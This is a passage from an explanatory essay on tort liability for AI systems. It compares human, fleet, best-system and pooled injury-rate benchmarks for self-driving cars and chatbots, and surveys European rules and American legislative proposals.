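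If Waymo's model is right, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have. But a careful driver might also have approached the school more slowly, which a comparison of braking does not measure. A test based only on the fleet record would not address approach speed either, since one minor injury barely changes the rate over hundreds of millions of miles. Under Koopman and Widen's approach, the central question would be whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

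### The perfection tax

The distinction between a malfunction and the ordinary risk of a working system matters beyond cars, and Geistfeld returned to it in July 2026. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and Geistfeld says it also treats a malfunction as such a departure. This works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to open when it detects certain physical triggers. If the airbag opens as specified and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

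Developers often give AI safety measures a goal instead, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design is then the safe outcome, so every crash or harmful answer departs from it. This makes the developer strictly liable for each failure, even if the developer was careful and the failure was hard to avoid. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

This theory makes the more protective developer easier to sue. Suppose one chatbot has a filter that blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous answers, and another has no filter. If a dangerous answer gets past the filter and injures someone, the victim has a claim because the developer intended to block that answer. If the unfiltered chatbot injures her, she has no claim under this theory because its developer never intended to block anything, though she might have another claim for bad design.

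Courts could avoid the problem by treating the trained model as the developer's intended design. Every copy of the filter, with its 1 percent failure rate, would then conform to that design, and the failure would be a question of design. Geistfeld's argument is strongest against a court that takes the developer's stated goal literally.

He proposes returning to the consumer expectations test of the 1965 Restatement, which he reads as a kind of guarantee about how a product will perform. Adequately warned consumers do not expect an AI system to prevent every harm, so one failure does not prove a malfunction. If the first developer had disclosed the 1 percent failure rate, a single dangerous answer would be within what users expected, but a filter that let through 20 percent would not.

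This test depends heavily on the warning. A developer could disclose a very high failure rate and then argue that nobody had expected better, unless the court also examined whether the design was reasonable. The test also suits bystanders poorly, because a pedestrian never agreed to use the car and probably never saw its insurance premium.

### The injured pedestrian under the fleet test

The developer's fleet has 2 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 4, so the fleet is twice as safe by this measure. If testing before launch showed the same result, and the developer disclosed the insurance premium, the pedestrian would probably lose under the 2017 test. It would not matter that an attentive driver would have stopped, or that the rival's fleet has only 1 injury crash per million miles. The developer would then pay nothing for this crash and would not have to change its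 software.

Her lawyer's best response may be to attack the statistics. If a fleet's true rate is exactly half the human rate, its test results are about as likely to miss the threshold as to meet it, and more miles will not change that. Civil courts normally require only that a fact be more likely true than not, a much lower standard than 95 percent confidence, but this developer could struggle to meet even that. Comparing the fleet with a careful driver instead of an average one would also help her, because the fleet would no longer be twice as safe.

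She could also win despite the fleet record by proving that a programming error or a faulty brake had stopped the car from responding. The developer would then be strictly liable and would need to correct the fault before it injured someone else.

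## Judging AI against other AI, or against everyone doing the task

The rival developer's better record hardly matters under the human and fleet tests, but it can help the pedestrian under the ordinary risk-utility test. It also counts towards Diamantis's proposed benchmark.

### Rivals and later versions as evidence

The pedestrian needs to show more than the rival system's better record to use it as a reasonable alternative design. Under the 1998 Restatement, she has to show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced her injuries, that the developer could have adopted it when it sold the car, and that its benefits outweighed its expense and any new dangers. If a more cautious braking setting would prevent 10 pedestrian injuries a year across the fleet but cause 15 injuries in rear-end collisions, it would not be a safer design, even though it would have spared this pedestrian.

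A product already on sale is good evidence that its design is feasible. But the developer can answer that the rival's cars cost $40,000 more, or that they run only in a few cities that the rival has mapped in detail. The pedestrian's lawyer may therefore do better to point to one feature, such as a thermal camera that detects people in the dark, than to argue that the developer should have copied the whole system. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the test to AI safeguards in a similar way, with alternatives that include better content filters, human oversight and a ban on creating certain sub-agents. Safeguards that users can easily get around are an unreasonable design if more robust ones were feasible.

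A later version of the developer's own system can be even more persuasive. The same company built it for the same cars, and an expert may be able to replay the sensor data from the crash to test whether it would have braked. But the company may have learned how to make the improvement only after the sale. US federal courts also restrict this kind of evidence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. If the developer improved the software after the crash, the pedestrian cannot use the improvement to prove that the old version was defective, but she can use it to prove that the improvement was feasible if the developer denies this. The restriction does not apply to an update that the developer released a week before the crash but had not yet installed on this car.

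### If the best system sets the standard

Under a simpler test, a system would be defective whenever a rival's is safer, regardless of cost. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, describes the difficulty with this test in *Robot Liability* (2018), a post on the Oxford Law Blogs. He considers a human driver the wrong comparison because algorithms outperform people in many ways but still cause some accidents that a person could have avoided. Comparing algorithms with each other solves this problem, but only products with the best algorithm would meet the standard. Every other manufacturer would have to pay for all the accidents its products cause, and Wagner finds it difficult to see how fair competition could continue.

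Suppose the safest fleet has 1 injury crash per million miles, the second safest has 1.2, and each crash causes $300,000 in harm. The leader pays nothing. The second company pays $360,000 per million miles, or 36 cents a mile, although its cars cause only 6 cents a mile more harm than the leader's. This would push the second company to improve or license the leader's software. It could also drive the company out of business even if its cars were far safer than human drivers. If a third company overtook the leader with an overnight update, the leader would become liable for its next crash without having changed anything.

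Comparing each system with the industry average would protect the second company, but some companies would always be below average, however safe they all became. The average also doesn't account for the cost of improvements. If every developer leaves out a $200 sensor that would prevent $500 of expected harm, their cars can all match the average even though each design fails the risk-utility test, and a developer slightly below the average may have no affordable way to catch up. However, a court needs only crash data to apply the average, whereas the risk-utility test usually requires expensive expert evidence about engineering.

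### Europe's answers

In 2019, a European Commission expert group on liability and new technologies treated the choice of benchmark as a question of vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. It recommended that a business using an autonomous machine in place of a human helper be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. The machine would at first have to meet the standard for people. Once machines outperformed people, it would have to match comparable technology that the business could be expected to use. A small hospital would therefore not be liable merely because a better surgical robot existed, if nobody could reasonably expect the hospital to have it. The sequence resembles Abbott's, but the business using the machine pays rather than its developer.

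The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which concerns manufacturers, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. Under the 2024 directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product is not defective merely because a better product, or a better version of the same one, came out earlier or later.

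This rule largely solves the best-system problem, because a competitor's improvement alone cannot make a product defective. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) explains that courts will generally still judge a product as it was when it went on the market. Exceptions apply to risks that remain under the manufacturer's control. For example, if a car relies on a live traffic-data service, the manufacturer can be liable if the service later becomes defective. It can also be liable for failing to supply a software update that the car needs to remain safe.

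The pedestrian therefore could not win in Europe just by proving that the rival's fleet had fewer crashes. She would have to explain why the public was entitled to expect this car to stop, perhaps by showing that an attentive driver would have stopped.

The Directive may not help people who receive bad advice. It excludes pure information, and Wagner thinks this exclusion covers an app that wrongly tells its user a mushroom is edible. If courts extended his reading to chatbots, a user poisoned after following a chatbot's advice would have to rely on national law.

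### Diamantis's pooled benchmark

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a standard that depends on neither the best system nor people alone. He thinks a purely human benchmark would be too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. But in many fields there are too few AI systems to compare with one another. He would therefore combine them with people:

pooled rate = (human injuries + AI injuries) ÷ (human activity + AI activity)

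An AI system is negligent if its injury rate is higher than the pooled rate. For driving, the rate is the number of injuries per mile.

Suppose humans drive 900 million miles a year with 4 injury crashes per million miles, and AI systems drive 100 million with an average of 1. Humans have 3,600 crashes and AI systems have 100, so the pooled rate is 3.7 per million miles. The developer in the pedestrian's case has a rate of 2, which is below the pooled rate, so it owes her nothing. Some years later, humans drive only 200 million miles and AI systems drive 800 million, at the same crash rates. Each group now has 800 crashes, and the pooled rate is 1.6. The developer's rate is still 2, which is now above the pooled rate, so the developer is negligent.

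The verdict changed between the two dates because people switched to safer cars. The developer's cars did not get worse, and neither human drivers nor AI systems as a group got any better. At these rates, the developer passes until AI systems drive two-thirds of all miles. Diamantis presents the rising standard as an advantage because it demands more of AI as the technology improves and spreads. The standard also gives developers some warning, since the pooled rate moves gradually and one rival's breakthrough changes it only slightly at first.

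The rule makes a company liable for all of the accidents its AI system causes or for none of them. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a 2024 Corporate Crime Reporter interview about a draft of the article, Diamantis said that a company whose cars had more accidents than the baseline would be liable for the accidents they caused. When asked, he confirmed that a company whose system had fewer accidents than the baseline would not be liable, even if a car malfunctioned and killed someone. Geistfeld, by contrast, would keep strict liability for malfunctions.

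Diamantis also argues that his standard encourages companies to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. This is true if a new system replaces human and AI driving in proportion to their shares of the road, but it may not replace them in that proportion. A system with a rate of 2 fails when the pooled rate is 1.6, even if all its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves at a rate of 4. A system with a rate of 3 passes when the pooled rate is 3.7, even if it takes all its passengers from a rival with a rate of 1.

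A large developer also has an advantage because its own crashes count towards the pooled rate. Suppose one company's fleet drives 800 million miles with a crash rate of 2, a rival's drives 100 million with a rate of 1, and humans drive 100 million with a rate of 4. The pooled rate is 2.1, so the large company passes even though its rival crashes half as often. If the large company drove every mile, its rate would equal the pooled rate and it could never be negligent under this test.

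In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds a similar circularity in medicine. If most competent doctors used the same AI model to diagnose an illness, a court comparing the model's error rate with the doctors' would largely be comparing the model with itself.

### Unequal roads, rare disasters and advice

Injury rates also depend on where a system operates. Suppose human and AI drivers together have 5 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive the same distance on each. The pooled rate is 3. Against that standard, a robotaxi that drives only in the city at a rate of 4 fails, although it is safer than the other traffic there. A robot truck that drives only on motorways passes with a rate of 2, twice the rate of the traffic around it. A developer could also meet the standard by withdrawing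 from difficult streets without improving its software.

Koopman and Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* that comparisons with human drivers should be like for like. Diamantis's standard partly allows for this, because it compares only those engaged in "the same type of conduct". A court could treat city driving as one type and motorway driving as another, much as Waymo weights its figures for human drivers by district. But every further division, such as by weather or time of day, leaves fewer miles in each pool and makes the rates less certain. It also gives the two sides more to argue about, since each will prefer the pool that favours its case.

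Rare disasters cause a different problem, because a good everyday record can keep a company from being liable for them. In the first calculation, suppose one company drives all 100 million AI miles and has 100 injury crashes. A faulty update then causes another 260 crashes in one afternoon. The company's rate rises to 3.6, still below 3.7, and the extra crashes raise the pooled rate to almost 4. The company owes nothing to any of the 260 victims, even if a cheap check would have caught the fault.

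A larger disaster would push the company over the limit, but the company might then be unable to pay. The formula also counts a broken wrist and a death as one injury each, though a court could fix this by weighting injuries by severity. The Hand formula, by contrast, counts the risk before a disaster happens. A 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring 50,000 people equals 50 expected injuries, which could justify an expensive precaution even if the fleet has never injured anyone.

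Driving accidents can be counted per mile, but advice has no obvious equivalent unit. Suppose one chatbot gives harmful advice once in every million messages and another gives it twice. If users of the first send 20 messages per conversation and users of the second send 5, the first chatbot is safer per message but twice as dangerous per conversation. Including humans in the comparison makes it harder, because nobody counts how often friends give each other medical advice or how often it hurts someone. Even accurate figures might mislead, since people may ask a chatbot about more serious problems than they discuss with their friends.

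Ramakrishnan thinks the difficulty is more serious for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions so badly that the house burns down. No group of people does a comparable job. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems would require deciding whether to include only models with a similar architecture or the same amount of computing power, and whether to compare the models alone or together with the software that other companies have built around them. Ramakrishnan sees no sensible way to decide. He accepts that statistical comparisons are more useful for systems with a single task, such as driving.

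### Judging the developer's own care

Ramakrishnan would ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing a potentially dangerous model, not whether the model itself acted reasonably. In one of his examples, a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might call the chatbot negligent. If it repeated an error from a database its developer had connected to it, its reliance on the database may have been reasonable. The user is just as ill in both cases, and Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should not escape liability for carelessly supplying bad information merely because the model used it reasonably.

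Judging the model could also lead developers to choose the wrong precautions. Suppose a model can help with cyberattacks. The developer could train it to refuse suspicious requests, or verify users' identities before giving them access to a version that refuses less often. If the developer is liable for the model's own negligence, it has a reason to choose refusal training, even if identity checks would prevent more attacks. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, a court would consider all the developer's precautions together, including those outside the model.

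This puts injured people at a disadvantage because they have to find out what happened inside the company. Ramakrishnan would reduce this burden when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. The behaviour itself would be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to reach a jury, which could still decide that the developer had been careful. He would also extend developers' duty of care to some emotional and financial harms that negligence law usually excludes, such as losses from a sales agent's fraud.

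Courts would still need to decide how much care is reasonable, so they would probably compare developers with one another again. Choi suggests in Lawfare that a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research, but cannot excuse itself by following an industry that lags behind. This approach compares companies' precautions instead of their models' injury rates, so it works even when there is no countable unit for calculating those rates.

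A developer may also avoid looking for dangers if its findings could later become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that his own proposal has this problem and concludes that liability cannot replace regulation that makes developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

### American proposals

Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld jointly lead the American Law Institute's project on AI, although Ramakrishnan's article criticises the kind of statistical baseline Geistfeld proposed for cars, at least when courts apply it to general-purpose models. The stated scope of the project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, is bodily injury and property damage. The Institute announced it in 2024 as a set of principles instead of a Restatement because, as Geistfeld explained, there were not yet enough court decisions to restate. The principles are meant to guide courts where no legislation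 applies, and could also inform new laws.

The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would give injured people a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability principles. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products and keep the existing tests for defects. It would also require courts to consider how well the developer tested the model, what safety measures it maintained, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time to prevent the harm.

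Under this bill, a developer could not avoid liability just by showing that its model matched the state of the art. If every leading company released models after a week of superficial testing, a court could find all the models defective. Complying with regulations or industry practice would not be a complete defence either. Developers would have to keep their test results and safety records for at least six years, and a court could assume that any records they could not produce were unfavourable.

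The bill excludes models built for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment, so it probably would not cover the car that hit the pedestrian. Her claim would still depend on her state's ordinary law of negligence and defective products.
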